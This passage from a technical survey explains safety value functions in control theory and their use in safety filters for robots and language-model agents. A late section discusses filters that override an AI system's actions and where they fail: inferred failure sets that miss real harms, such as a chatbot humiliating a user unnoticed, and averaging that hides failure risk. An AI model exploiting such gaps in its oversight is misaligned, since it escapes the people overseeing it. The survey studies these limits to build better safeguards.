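The paper works this out for a controller whose goal is to reach the set. It remarks that replacing the infimum with a supremum gives the version for avoiding the set, but that isn't quite true where the value is zero. In the earlier switching example, the velocity can only be −1 or +1, and every position except 0 is a failure. If h = −|x| near 0, the value at 0 is zero even though failure is certain.

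The restriction matters more for this value than for the usual one, because every safe state has value zero. A learned version needs a threshold slightly below zero, so it can classify a state as safe even though a brief or late failure follows. With λ = 1 per second and h = −1 in the failure set, a failure that starts five seconds from now and lasts a tenth of a second contributes only −0.0006. The value also no longer measures a safe state's margin.

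### Looking further ahead

A one-step target moves information about a failure back by only one step per update. *λ-Reachability*, by Chen and colleagues, looks a random number of steps ahead along a recorded run. With positive meaning safe, it computes the target for a state as follows:

1. Pick a number of steps n by continuing after each step with probability λ. At λ = 0.99, n is 100 on average.
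2. Take the smallest margin over those n steps.
3. With probability δⁿ, also take the network's value at the state where the steps end, and use the smaller of the two. Otherwise ignore that value.

If λ = 0, n is always 1, and the average target is the same as in the 2019 equation, with δ in place of γ. For larger λ, the update is a contraction with factor (1 − λ)δ/(1 − λδ). When λ and δ are both 0.99, this factor is just under one half, so one update at least halves the error. Halving the error can take 69 updates when λ = 0.

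The bias is smaller but in the same direction. For the state that fails in n steps, solving the equation with λ = δ gives a value of 1 − 2λⁿ(1 + n(1 − λ)). With both set to 0.99, this value becomes positive at 167 steps, compared with 69 for the one-step equation. Chen and colleagues prove that the bias disappears as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed, so the value can be made accurate without giving up the contraction.

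They tested the method on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with 37 degrees of freedom. The robot already had a walking policy, and the network had to predict whether the robot would fall or a flying ball would hit it. The one-step baseline used the 2019 equation with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. In the table, "warning time" is the time between the first warning and the failure, as a share of the longest possible warning time. "Missed" is the share of states leading to failure that the network classified as safe.

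| Task | Warning time, λ = 0.99 | Warning time, one-step | Missed, λ = 0.99 | Missed, one-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat ground, simulated | 99.98% | 22.1% | 0.2% | 49.3% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 97.9% | 21.9% | 6.5% | 59.7% |
| Flying balls, simulated | 99.4% | 22.6% | 6.1% | 60.5% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 80.9% | 62.1% | 20.3% | 45.2% |
| Flying balls, real robot | 73.6% | 13.5% | 30.5% | 72.2% |

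Most of the gain probably comes from faster learning rather than the smaller bias. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 barely changes the bias, since doomed states look safe from 70 steps away instead of 69. Yet on simulated flat ground, the same change in λ cut the missed states from 47 to 32 per cent and doubled the warning time. All the networks were trained for 2,000 steps, so the slower ones might have caught up with more training.

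On the real robot, the network still missed between a fifth and a third of the states that led to failure. A network trained directly on the worst margins of complete runs missed 20 and 23 per cent of them, so a better learning rule alone wouldn't remove most of these errors. All the networks learned in simulation, and Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensor readings made long predictions less reliable. On real flat ground, λ = 0.5 did slightly better than λ = 0.99.

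These values describe one fixed walking policy under the pushes and throws that occurred in the data. A negative value means that this policy will fail, though another might not, because the values don't include a maximum over policies. They also don't include a minimum over disturbances, so a positive value doesn't guarantee that the policy would withstand a harder push.

### Checking a value by running the policy

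The simplest check on a learned value is to simulate the learned policy from the state in question. Hsu and colleagues use the network as an "untrusted oracle", to propose actions but not to decide whether a state is safe. If the simulated run reaches the target without failing, the state counts as winning. For the simulated car, this reduced false-success rates of 6.6 and 7.9 per cent to zero. The rate has to be zero because the check and the definition of success use the same simulator. A poor policy makes the check reject some winning states, but doesn't make it accept losing ones.

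Without a disturbance, one successful run in an accurate simulator shows that failure can be avoided from that run's starting state. If the task is only to avoid failure, the run must also end in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, because a finite simulation cannot by itself show that a system will stay safe forever.

If the disturbance is random, 299 independent runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 per cent. This guarantee applies to disturbances drawn from the same distribution as in the simulation, not to the worst ones within the bounds. A search for bad disturbances, like the one in the game with two cars, can show that a state is unsafe, but if it finds none, an untried sequence may still cause failure.

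### Moving the zero level

Runs can also correct the network's threshold. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns the errors on a set of test cases into a guarantee about the next case. One way to apply it here is the following:

1. Draw starting states at random and run the learned policy from each, until 999 runs have failed.
2. Note the value that the network gave to each of these 999 starting states.
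3. Take the tenth highest of these values as the new threshold, and call a state safe only if its value is above it.

Suppose we draw another failing state from the same distribution. It is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 states, counting itself and the other 999. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the method calls it safe with probability at most 1 per cent. This bound requires no assumption about the network, but a poor network raises the threshold, so the method rejects more safe states.

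The 1 per cent is an average over failing states, and the errors may all lie in one region. It also applies only if the states in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. A controller with a task near the edge of the safe set visits states there much more often than random sampling does, and a small error in V at those states flips the sign.

### Bounds from both sides

A guarantee for every state requires a model. Tabbara and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on V for each cell of a grid. They assume no disturbance and known limits on how fast the margin and the dynamics vary between states. For example, if the margin is 0.5 at the centre of a cell that extends 0.1 in each direction, and it changes by at most 1.41 per unit of distance, then every margin in the cell lies between 0.36 and 0.64. The same reasoning gives a box that contains every state the system can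 reach from the cell in one step. This box usually overlaps several cells, so they compute the lower bound as if the system moves to the worst of them and the upper bound as if it moves to the best.

A positive lower bound proves that the whole cell is safe. If the upper bound is at most zero and the controller has finitely many actions, the whole cell is doomed. A margin of exactly zero counts as failure here. The program can split the remaining, unclassified cells and repeat the calculation. When the task is to avoid failure, this method needs no discount, because the iteration stops with finitely many cells, as it did in the row of five cells.

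Tabbara and colleagues studied a car that moves at constant speed and must avoid a disc. On a grid of 1.7 million cells, they proved that 56 per cent of the cells were safe and that failure was unavoidable from another 27 per cent. The other 17 per cent stayed unclassified. They then simulated one random state from each of the 973,616 safe cells for 1,000 steps, and every run kept at least the guaranteed margin.

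The value function for reaching a target uses the discount γᵗ, which doesn't affect its sign because the controller only has to arrive at some finite time. With the discount, a higher value also guarantees an earlier arrival. If the lower bound on the value is 0.1, the target function never exceeds 0.5 and γ = 0.96, the system arrives within 39 steps, because 0.5 · 0.96ᵗ would be below 0.1 at any later step. On the grid for the car, this calculation took about three seconds. A conventional differential-equation solver took more than two hours on a comparable grid and gave no guarantee for states on either side of the boundary, although it solved a continuous-time version of the problem.

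Bounds of this kind can check a network's sign wherever the cells are classified, but like other grid methods, they become harder to compute as the number of variables grows. After splitting cells, the method classified 98 per cent of the state space for a two-variable system and 94 per cent for a four-variable one. For a five-variable bicycle model, it had classified 11.5 per cent when the next round of splitting exceeded the computer's 18 gigabytes of memory.

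## Where else in control theory does the same construction appear?

Some branches of control theory find the safe set without a value function, and others give each state a number with a different meaning. The most similar is *viability theory*, which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book. Given a constraint set K, here the states outside the failure set, the *viability kernel* of K is the set of states from which some control signal keeps the system in K forever. If there is no disturbance, failure means ℓ < 0, and a best control signal exists, the kernel is the set where the infinite-horizon V is at least zero. In the earlier example of a point that can only move left or right at full speed, no best signal exists, so the kernel of {0} is empty even though V(0) = 0.

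Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, give a simple example. A point with x ≥ 0 moves according to ẋ = x + u, where the control u lies between −1 and 1, and K is the interval from 0 to 2. At x = 1, u = −1 holds the point still. Beyond 1, the drift is stronger than the control, so the point leaves K whatever the controller does. The kernel is therefore the interval from 0 to 1. With the margin 2 − x, cut off below at −2, V is 1 at x = 1 and −2 for every x > 1.

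Methods based on differential equations struggle with such jumps. *Anytime computation algorithms for approach-evasion differential games* (2013) notes that these methods need a continuous value function, which many games lack, and that viability methods don't need one. A kernel can also be used to find the value function. If we add a coordinate y that never changes and require ℓ(x) ≥ y at all times, the kernel contains the pairs (x, y) with y ≤ V(x), because V(x) is the largest margin the controller can maintain from x. These pairs form the region under the graph of V.

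Numerical viability methods usually need a grid too. According to Tabbara and colleagues, a kernel computed on a finite grid can include unsafe states and leave out safe ones. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) avoids including unsafe states by treating the offset between a state and its grid point as a disturbance. A controller that keeps the system safe for every offset up to the size of a cell also keeps it safe for the actual offset. As the cells shrink, the artificial disturbance vanishes and the result approaches the true kernel.

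### Kernels with an opponent

When a disturbance acts on the system, the kernel depends on who reacts to whom. The *leadership kernel* contains the states from which the controller can stay in K even if it commits first, and the *discriminating kernel* contains those from which it can stay in K if it reacts to the disturbance. Apart from complications where the value is exactly zero, these are the sets where V⁻ ≥ 0 and V⁺ ≥ 0, respectively, and they correspond to the victory domains discussed earlier.

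A winch shows how far apart they can be. A load hangs x metres above the floor and sinks at half a metre per second. The winch can add a speed u between −1 and 1, but the disturbance w, which is −1 or 1, can reverse it at any moment:

ẋ = u·w − 0.5

A controller that sees w before choosing u can set u = w and raise the load at half a metre per second, so the discriminating kernel contains every height from zero up. If the controller must choose u first, the disturbance can pick the sign of w that makes u·w at most zero. The load then sinks at half a metre per second or faster until it hits the floor, so the leadership kernel is empty.

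Both notions require care at the boundary of the set. For a controller that commits first, Choi and colleagues require only that, for every ε and every time T, some control signal keeps the state within ε of the set until T. Cardaliaguet used the same tolerance to solve the game ẋ = u + w. Hirsch and colleagues connect the difficulty at V = 0 with leadership domains. For discriminating domains, *Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games* (2019) notes that the theorem linking the geometric definition to actual play requires convexity.

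Papers also use the kernel names inconsistently. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) defines the discriminating kernel as the states from which some control keeps the system in K for every disturbance. That definition is closer to a leadership kernel, so readers have to check the order of play in each paper.

### Target tubes and games on graphs

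The discrete-time version is older than viability theory. In 1971, Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes studied how to keep an uncertain system inside a *target tube*, a sequence of sets X₀, X₁, …, X_N that the state must occupy at steps 0 to N. Their recursion starts from the end, with S_N = X_N, and works backwards:

Sₖ = the states x in Xₖ for which some u puts f(x, u, w) in Sₖ₊₁ for every w

This is the discrete-time Isaacs equation without the magnitudes. If ℓₖ is at least zero exactly on Xₖ, and the maxima and minima exist, then Sₖ is the set where the value at step k is at least zero. In the row of five cells, the set starts as cells 0–3, shrinks to cells 0–2 after one round, and shrinks to cells 0 and 1 after two.

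Over an infinite horizon, the recursion can converge to the wrong set. For example, suppose a controller first picks any whole number n, and the system then runs for n steps and fails. The controller can survive any finite horizon by picking a large enough n, so no round of the recursion removes the starting state, even though failure is certain. This cannot happen if the sets are compact and the dynamics are continuous, or if there are finitely many states and actions.

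Computer scientists solve the finite version as a *safety game* on a graph. Each vertex belongs to the controller or to the disturbance, and its owner chooses the edge along which the play continues. The *attractor* of the failure set is the set of vertices from which the disturbance can force a failure:

1. Start with the failed vertices.
2. Add every disturbance vertex that has at least one edge into the set.
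3. Add every controller vertex whose edges all lead into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If the margin is +1 outside the failure set and −1 inside it, step 2 computes the minimum over w and step 3 computes the maximum over u. The vertices outside the attractor are those where V = 1. An algorithm that counts each controller vertex's remaining escape edges processes each edge only once. Running it for each threshold c also recovers V for any other margin ℓ, because V(x) < c exactly when x lies in the attractor of the vertices with ℓ < c.

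The method works only if the players take turns. If they move simultaneously in the one-step game where the controller had to match the disturbance's number, neither player has a sure win. The controller then does best by choosing at random, which gives it an even chance of avoiding failure, and the value becomes a probability.

### Requirements written as formulas

Engineers often write requirements for cars and aircraft in *signal temporal logic*, a language for statements about how quantities change over time. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas in 2009, and Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler in 2010, showed how to score a trajectory against a formula in this logic. The score, called *robustness*, is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it.

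| Formula | Robustness |
| --- | --- |
| the margin is at least zero | ℓ(x) at the present moment |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A | the minimum of A's robustness over time |
| eventually A | the maximum of A's robustness over time |
| A until B | the maximum over τ of the smaller of B's robustness at τ and A's lowest robustness up to τ |

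The formula "always not failing" therefore has robustness min ℓ(xₜ), which is the innermost part of the definition of V. In the two-player game, V is the highest robustness that the controller can guarantee. The robustness of "not failing until in the target" is the score of a reach-avoid game.

More complicated formulas still have a robustness, but the best guaranteed robustness may no longer depend on the state alone. Suppose a robot must always reach a charger within the next two steps, and a function that is positive at the charger takes the values −2, 1, −1, −3 and 2 at successive steps. The maxima over the three complete windows are 1, 1 and 2, so the robustness is their minimum, 1. Whether the robot can still meet the requirement from a given place depends on how long ago it last charged. The designer must add that time to the state for dynamic programming to work, and every added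 variable makes the grid larger.

### A probability in place of a margin

Stochastic reachability assumes that the disturbance w follows a known probability distribution. In 2008, Alessandro Abate, Maria Prandini, John Lygeros and Shankar Sastry developed it for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. The value p(x) is the highest probability of avoiding failure over the horizon that a controller can achieve from state x. An average over w replaces the minimum, as in the learned version for random dynamics.

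Suppose the disturbance in the row of five cells pushes right with probability 0.1 at each step. From cell 2, a single push leads to failure one step later, so the probability of surviving three steps is 0.9² = 0.81, and the probability of surviving ten is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. From cells 0 and 1, the probability of survival is 1 for any number of steps.

Cells 0 and 1 are also the worst-case safe set. The two sets match whenever there are finitely many disturbances, each with positive probability, because any sequence that causes failure then has some chance of happening. If the user instead accepts a survival probability of at least 0.8, cell 2 is acceptable for three steps but not for four, where the probability is 0.73.

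The controller can't always keep the system inside a set defined by such a level, as it can with the worst-case safe set. A system that starts in cell 2 with a survival probability of 0.81 may be in cell 3 a moment later, where its survival probability is zero. However, p remains informative when the noise is unbounded. If a large enough gust can push the system into failure from anywhere, no state is safe in the worst case, but some states are still much less risky than others.

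### When a penalty is large enough

Maximizing a sum of rewards with a penalty for failure can also keep a system safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, without disturbances, a finite penalty is enough if systems that can no longer avoid failure fail soon enough. A reward t seconds from now has weight e^(−t/τ), as does the penalty P for a failure at that time.

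The resulting value function is called *safe* if every controller that is optimal for it avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel and achieves as much reward as any other controller that does so. In continuous time, the value function is safe if the highest penalised value outside the kernel is lower than the lowest value inside it, because leaving the kernel is then never optimal.

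Let T be the longest time for which any controller can postpone failure from outside the kernel, R the highest reward rate there, and m the lowest value that the task has inside the kernel when failure is forbidden. A system outside the kernel can collect at most Rτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) before it fails, and then loses at least P·e^(−T/τ). The difference is below m if

P > (Rτ − m)e^(T/τ) − Rτ

With R = 1, m = 0 and τ = 10 seconds, a penalty of about 17 is enough if failure comes within 10 seconds. The penalty has to be about 1,500 for 50 seconds and about 220,000 for 100 seconds. A larger penalty than necessary does no harm in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that it can make exploration and numerical calculation harder.

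The safe set is again a level set, but the threshold lies between the highest value outside the kernel and the lowest value inside it, rather than at zero. A value's distance from the threshold measures reward, so it doesn't show how close a safe state is to failure.

The main restriction is the bound T. In the example ẋ = x + u, a point starting at 1.001 can stay below 2 for 6.9 seconds, and one starting at 1.000001 can do so for 13.8 seconds. This time grows without limit as the starting point approaches 1, so no finite T exists and the formula gives no penalty. The same happens in other continuous-time models whose dynamics are Lipschitz. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are often wrong about very long times to failure, and that real systems usually fail within some bounded time. That may justify the method in practice, but the proof then applies to a different model from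 the one the engineer uses for control.

The result also fails when the designer accepts some risk. In one example, an agent can take an action that earns a reward and then leads to failure, and the best policy within the risk limit takes it with probability 0.1. If the penalty for failure is below 10, always taking the action is optimal, and if it is above 10, never taking it is optimal. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the action gives the same score, so policies that break the limit are also optimal.

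### Limiting how fast safety may fall

*Control barrier functions* certify that a controller can keep the system in a chosen set, and they also limit how quickly it may approach the edge. In the version with a disturbance, a barrier function h is smooth, is at least zero exactly on the chosen set, and satisfies

max over u, min over w, of ∇h · f(x, u, w) ≥ −α(h(x))

at every state in the set. Here ∇h is the gradient of h, and α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(h) = γh. A controller that respects this limit keeps h above the curve h(x₀)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. (In this part, γ is a rate of decay and not a discount factor per step.)

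For the braking car on a dry road, V = d − v²/16 works as a barrier function. At 30 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, V is 5, and the condition requires braking of at least 8 − 2γ metres per second squared. With γ = 1 the driver must brake at 6, and with γ = 4 the driver need not brake at all. With γ = 0, V may not fall, so the driver must brake at the full 8, even a kilometre from the wall. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* makes the general point that policies that are optimal for V are often too restrictive to use for anything except safety.

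The infinite-horizon V satisfies the barrier condition wherever it is at least zero and has a gradient. Its equation says that the smaller of ℓ − V and H is zero, so H is at least zero, and −α(V) is at most zero when V is at least zero. A finite-horizon V frozen at one moment can break the condition. For the car on the wet road with one second left, V = d − v + 3. At 17 metres and 20 metres per second, V is zero and falls at 14 metres per second even under full braking. The car is safe only for the next second, so the controller can't keep it in the frozen safe set.

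Kinks are a milder problem. For systems without a disturbance, Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, handle them as the theory of viscosity solutions does. Where h has a kink, every smooth function that touches h from above there must satisfy the barrier condition in its place. They prove that a continuous function passes this test exactly when it gives the guarantee engineers want. The guarantee is that, from any state with h(x) > 0 and for any fraction θ below 1, some control signal keeps h above the permitted decay curve that starts at θh(x).

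This extension is needed even for simple shapes such as an open square, which no smooth barrier function can certify. With it, if the infinite-horizon V is continuous, the larger of V and 0 passes the test for every α. The guarantee covers only states with h > 0, because without further assumptions the controller may be unable to stay in the set where h ≥ 0.

If V is discontinuous, there may be no continuous barrier function. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, by Maghenem and Sanfelice, gives an example in the plane where the origin is the only safe state. The system stays at the origin if it starts there. Ever smaller circles surround the origin, and a state that starts on one of them circulates on it forever. Between two neighbouring circles, the state spirals outwards to the larger one.

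A continuous barrier function that never falls below zero along safe runs would have to be negative on every circle. But if it doesn't decrease as the state spirals outwards, its value on each circle is at least its value on the next smaller one. As the circles shrink, these values approach the value at the origin, which is at least zero, so the function can't be negative on any circle. Maghenem and Sanfelice solve this by letting the barrier function also depend on time. With the margin −|x|, V has the correct sign everywhere in this example, but it jumps at every circle.

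### Barrier functions from a game

Designers often construct barrier functions by hand, and the resulting set can be much smaller than the true safe set. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* instead computes one from a game in which later margins count for more:

B(x, t) = min over δ, max over u(·), min over s ≥ t, of e^(γ(s − t)) ℓ(x_s)

where s runs up to the final time. The weights are positive, so they don't change the sign of any margin, and B has the same safe set as V. They do change which moment is the worst. If the weights double every second, the margins 10, 6, 4 and 5 become 10, 12, 16 and 40. The minimum is 10 instead of 4, because the margin never fell by more than half in any second. The equation for B is

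min{ ℓ − B, ∂B/∂t + H + γB } = 0

and its second term contains the barrier condition with α(B) = γB. In a simulation of a point with limited acceleration, larger values of γ made the controller less cautious, and at γ = 0.5 it reached its target.

Over an infinite horizon, the growing weights can drive B to minus infinity. Choi and colleagues use ẋ = x + u to compare this formulation with three others. With γ = 2, the values are:

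| Value function | Weight on the margin | x = 0.5 | x = 1.1 | x = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Discounted margins | e^(−2t) | 0 | −0.0025 | −1 |
| Barrier-value function | e^(2t) | 1.5 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Forward value function | e^(2t), for past times t ≤ 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

Discounting removes the jump at x = 1, but the value is again flat across the safe set, so its slope there can't guide a controller. The forward value function stays finite and continuous because it looks into the past, where the weights shrink. It starts from a set C and a function h_C that is positive inside C, and records the highest weighted value of h_C on the way to the present state. The control tries to keep this value low and the disturbance tries to raise it. The value W is positive at the states that the system can't have reached without passing through C, and it satisfies

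min{ W − h_C, H + γW } = 0

The second term is again the barrier condition. If W is smooth wherever it is positive, it is a barrier function. Conversely, any barrier function with α(h) = γh equals its own forward value function inside its set.

But a positive W doesn't mean that a state is safe. In the table, every path to 1.1 and 3 has passed through K, so W is positive at both, even though failure is unavoidable from 1.1 and 3 is already outside K. The designer must start from a set in which the controller can keep the system, or check that the states with W > 0 avoid the failure set. The region where W is positive can also have corners through which the system is bound to escape. It has two such corners when the system is a point with limited acceleration and C is circular.

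Choi and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to hold it at every angle. They found the largest safe set by ordinary backward reachability, fitted a smooth boundary to it, and then computed W. A controller that satisfied the barrier condition for W kept the pendulum within the limits under the worst disturbances. When they used the signed distance to the limits as the barrier function instead, the condition was sometimes impossible to meet, and the pendulum often exceeded the limits even with the best available control.

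## How is the value function used to override unsafe actions, in robots and in language-model agents?

A *safety filter* lets a task policy, such as a human driver or a neural network, control a system, but replaces any action that would take the system out of the safe set. Wang and colleagues define it by three parts. The *fallback policy* chooses actions only to avoid failure. The *monitor* checks whether the system would still be safe after a proposed action. The *intervention rule* either allows the proposed action or replaces it.

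The safety value function supplies all three. Define the value of an action u in state x as

Q(x, u) = min{ ℓ(x), min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

Q is the margin that the controller can guarantee if it takes action u now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The monitor computes Q for the proposed action, and the intervention rule passes the action on if Q ≥ 0. The fallback policy picks the action with the highest Q.

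Suppose the system starts in a state with V ≥ 0, and the maxima and minima exist. As shown earlier, some action keeps V at or above zero whatever the disturbance. The fallback policy picks such an action and the monitor passes only such actions, so the system never fails, even if the task policy proposes unsafe actions.

Engineers call the switch at zero *least restrictive* because no filter with this guarantee can block fewer actions. If Q(x, u) < 0 in a safe state x, some disturbance can lead to a state from which no policy can guarantee safety, so a filter that allowed u would lose its guarantee.

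### The last moment to brake

In the braking-car example, the car is on a dry road, 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, and the driver never brakes. V starts at 5. If the filter acts ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres per step, so V falls to 3 and then to 1. Another step without braking would lower V to −1, so the filter brakes fully at 26 metres, and the car stops 1 metre from the wall.

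A filter that checked only whether the current V was positive would let the driver continue at V = 1, and a tenth of a second later the car could no longer stop in time. The filter therefore has to evaluate the next state or override the driver at a threshold above zero.

The fallback policy doesn't have to be the best one. If it brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop from this speed. A filter whose monitor accounts for this longer stopping distance is still safe, but it has to intervene at 50 metres instead of 25, which gives the driver less freedom.

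Designing for the worst disturbance has a similar drawback. A filter designed for a wet road brakes at 33.3 metres. If the road is dry, the car slows faster than predicted, V rises, and after three tenths of a second the filter can return control to the driver. If the driver still doesn't brake, control passes back and forth. The barrier-based filters of the previous section avoid these jolts by braking earlier and more gently.

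The same rule works for requirements other than avoiding a fixed set. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to requirements written as logical formulas, using the history so far in place of the state. The filter intervenes only when the task policy's next action would make the formula impossible to satisfy.

In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) simplify the problem for robots that follow a fixed motion plan. They define V as the smallest margin along the path the robot would take under the plan, with no maximum over controls. Their filter stays off when the path passes close to an obstacle without touching it, whereas a filter based on distance alone might push the robot away. They call the resulting safe set the least conservative, but that holds only for the unmodified plan, because a robot whose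 plan leads into an obstacle could often still steer around it.

### When the state is a conversation

Bajcsy and Fisac extend the filter to a game between an AI system and a person. The state z is the AI system's internal representation of the interaction, such as a language model's numerical encoding of a conversation. The AI system's action u may be a sentence or an online operation, and the person's action w may be a reply or a purchase. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The advice to take a bowl is harmless at first, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter should change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

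The real failures in this game are states of the world and the person, such as injury or financial ruin. The AI system often can't observe them, so the analysis uses an *inferred failure set*, which contains the internal states in which the system assesses that a failure may have happened. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for it: rules that designers write, common sense a model has learned from its training data, direct feedback from a user (about an allergy, for example), and needs the system infers from a person's behaviour.

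The designer must also choose a *predictive action bound*, which gives the set of human actions that the analysis allows for each internal state. If the bound allowed every action, few sentences would be safe, because a person could respond to almost any of them by doing something disastrous. A narrower bound might exclude cases where people knowingly harm themselves. Within the bound, the analysis treats the person as an adversary and ignores how likely each action is.

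Their theorem then has the same form as the argument for the car. If the monitor rates the starting state as safe under the fallback policy, and the person stays within the bound, the filtered system never enters the inferred failure set, whatever the task policy proposes. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The monitor must correctly predict whether the fallback policy will succeed after each action, which also requires an accurate model of how the interaction unfolds.
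- The person must stay within the bound. A user who does something outside it can cause a failure that the filter never considered.
- The inferred failure set must contain the real failures. A chatbot that humiliates a user without registering it satisfies the theorem, because its internal state never entered the set.

### An average can hide a failure

The next internal state also depends on what the AI system observes, o. Bajcsy and Fisac handle this with an average:

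Q(z, u, w) = min{ ℓ(z), average over o of V(f(z, u, w, o)) }

Suppose the present margin is 1 and a proposed action leads to a state with V = +1 with probability 0.9 and to one with V = −1 with probability 0.1. The average V is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The paper's "perfect" filter uses this Q as its monitor, so it would allow the action, even though one time in ten the system reaches a state from which failure can't be ruled out.

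If the margin is +1 outside the failure set and −1 inside it, the averaged value has a simple meaning. A run that avoids failure contributes +1 and a run that fails contributes −1, so if p is the probability of avoiding failure,

V = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The sign of V then shows only whether survival is more likely than not. Six steps that each carry a 10 per cent risk of failure leave a survival probability of 0.53 and a value of 0.06, which still counts as safe. Averaging also makes the sign depend on the size of the margins. If the bad outcome in the first example had V = −10, the filter would block the same action.

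The theorem holds again if we replace the average with a minimum over observations, because the bad outcome then makes Q = −1. But a learned model usually assigns some probability to almost every outcome, so a strict minimum could block every action. The designer needs to limit either which outcomes count or, explicitly, the probability of failure.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) takes the second route, for language-model agents that use software tools. The designer sets a ceiling on the probability of irreversible harm within a task of bounded length. The method uses logs of past runs to estimate a range of plausible transition probabilities, and bounds the risk under the worst of them. This bound holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for every agent that acts through the filter. With a ceiling of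 5 per cent, such a filter would have to block the action described above, however large or small the margins were.

### Filters that work from camera images

Robots offer a more controlled test of value functions on learned states. The *latent safety filter* of Nakamura and colleagues uses the world model and learned margin described earlier. Its value function and fallback policy learn entirely from runs that the world model generates. Before each step, the filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed action and allows the action if V at that state exceeds a threshold. To allow for errors and delays, the threshold was 0.4 in a simulated task with blocks and 0.3 on a real robot.

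The first test used a simulated car avoiding a disc, a problem where the true V can be computed on a grid. A filter given only images and the car's heading wrongly rated 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. From 250 starting states where the best controller could avoid the disc, the learned fallback avoided it in 240 cases, and a fallback given the true state did so in 246.

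In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recorded run, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the margin became negative at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, a block fell in 36 per cent without the filter and 20 per cent with it. With the filter, the arm completed the task in every run in which no block fell. A rival filter that estimated the risk of failure was sensitive to its risk limit. At a limit of 0.1, blocks fell in 28 per cent of runs. At 0.05, they fell in 22 per cent, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70 per cent.

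The real robot had to lift an open bag of sweets. One task policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it picked the bag up by the wrong end and spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 runs, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

The filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with a different brand of sweets that came in stiffer bags. In one of those runs it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the earlier ones, while the world model mispredicted how they would move. They also stress that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data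 must include failures.

Later work looks at each of these weak points. Kim and colleagues call cases like the overheating wax *estimation gaps*. In a *prediction gap*, a failure is visible once it happens, but the earlier images don't show that it is coming. Adding touch or heat sensors made their robot safer and more cautious. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much unnecessary caution such losses of information cause in a filter.

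*When World Models Lie* addresses overly optimistic world models, which delay the safety filter's intervention. Its filter compares predicted latent states with the ones the robot reaches, builds an uncertainty set from the recent errors, and uses the lowest V in that set, so it becomes more cautious when the model has just been wrong.

### A disturbance for a learned model

The 2025 latent filter also averages V if its world model predicts several possible next states. A footnote in the paper suggests using a risk measure or the worst of several samples instead. In October 2026, Seo and Bajcsy went further by putting a disturbance back into the game.

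Nobody can write down what wind or friction looks like in a latent space. Their method, LUCID, therefore lets the disturbance alter the world model's predicted distribution over next states, within two limits:

1. The altered distribution must stay close to the original. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.
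2. The resulting states must resemble the training data, according to a separate detector. Otherwise the disturbance could invent scenes that no robot would ever meet.

Conformal prediction sets both limits from held-out runs. A second network then learns the most harmful disturbance while the controller learns to withstand it.

The method still takes an average, but over the worst distribution within the limits. In the example with the average of 0.8, the disturbance would have to raise the probability of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.5 to bring the average down to zero. The divergence between those two distributions is

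0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51

With a limit above 0.51 the filter would block the action, and with a lower one it would allow it.

Seo and Bajcsy tested the method on the vehicle with reversible steering and on a version in which the disturbance pushes the vehicle at up to 0.3 metres per second in each direction. All the filters used the same world model and discounted training, so differences in their results come from how they treat uncertainty. In the table, "missed" is the share of unsafe states that the filter rated safe, and "false alarms" is the share of safe states that it rated unsafe.

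| Disturbance | How the filter treats uncertainty | Missed | False alarms | Runs that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed steering | average | 13.0% | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| Reversed steering | worst of ten samples | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Reversed steering | LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Pushes | average | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Pushes | worst of ten samples | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| Pushes | LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

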